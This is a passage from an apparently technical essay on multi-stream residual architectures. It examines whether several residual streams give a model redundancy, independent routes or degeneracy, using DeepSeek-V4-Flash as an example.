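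### Which ordinary notions return

A model with several streams can store a second copy of a signal, because erasing the signal from one stream need not erase it from another. But a layer that reads a weighted sum of the streams receives two copies with different errors as one blended signal, so it can't compare them as the telephone listener compared the copies of each digit. To correct errors, some layers would have to read the copies separately and pass on the results in a form that a later layer could compare.

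A model with several residual streams has spare parts in a limited sense. A researcher can remove one stream and leave the others in place. But the streams wouldn't fail independently, because the same attention and MLP layers write to all of them. If a head fails, every stream that normally receives its output is affected.

Separate routes are most plausible in the second half of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where the mixers carry each stream forward almost unchanged. Even there, attention and MLP layers can move information from one stream to another. Across the whole model, 38 per cent of these layers write mainly to a different stream from the one they mainly read. It would therefore be a mistake to count the four streams as four separate routes, as it is to count paths through a single stream as separate.

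Degeneracy changes least when a model has several streams, since it never required separate connections. Two heads with different mechanisms can still produce interchangeable writes, but they must write to streams that the later layer reads. Specialising the streams could make it harder for one head to replace another. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) trains different streams for different objectives, and the more their contents diverge, the less likely it is that one stream could replace another.
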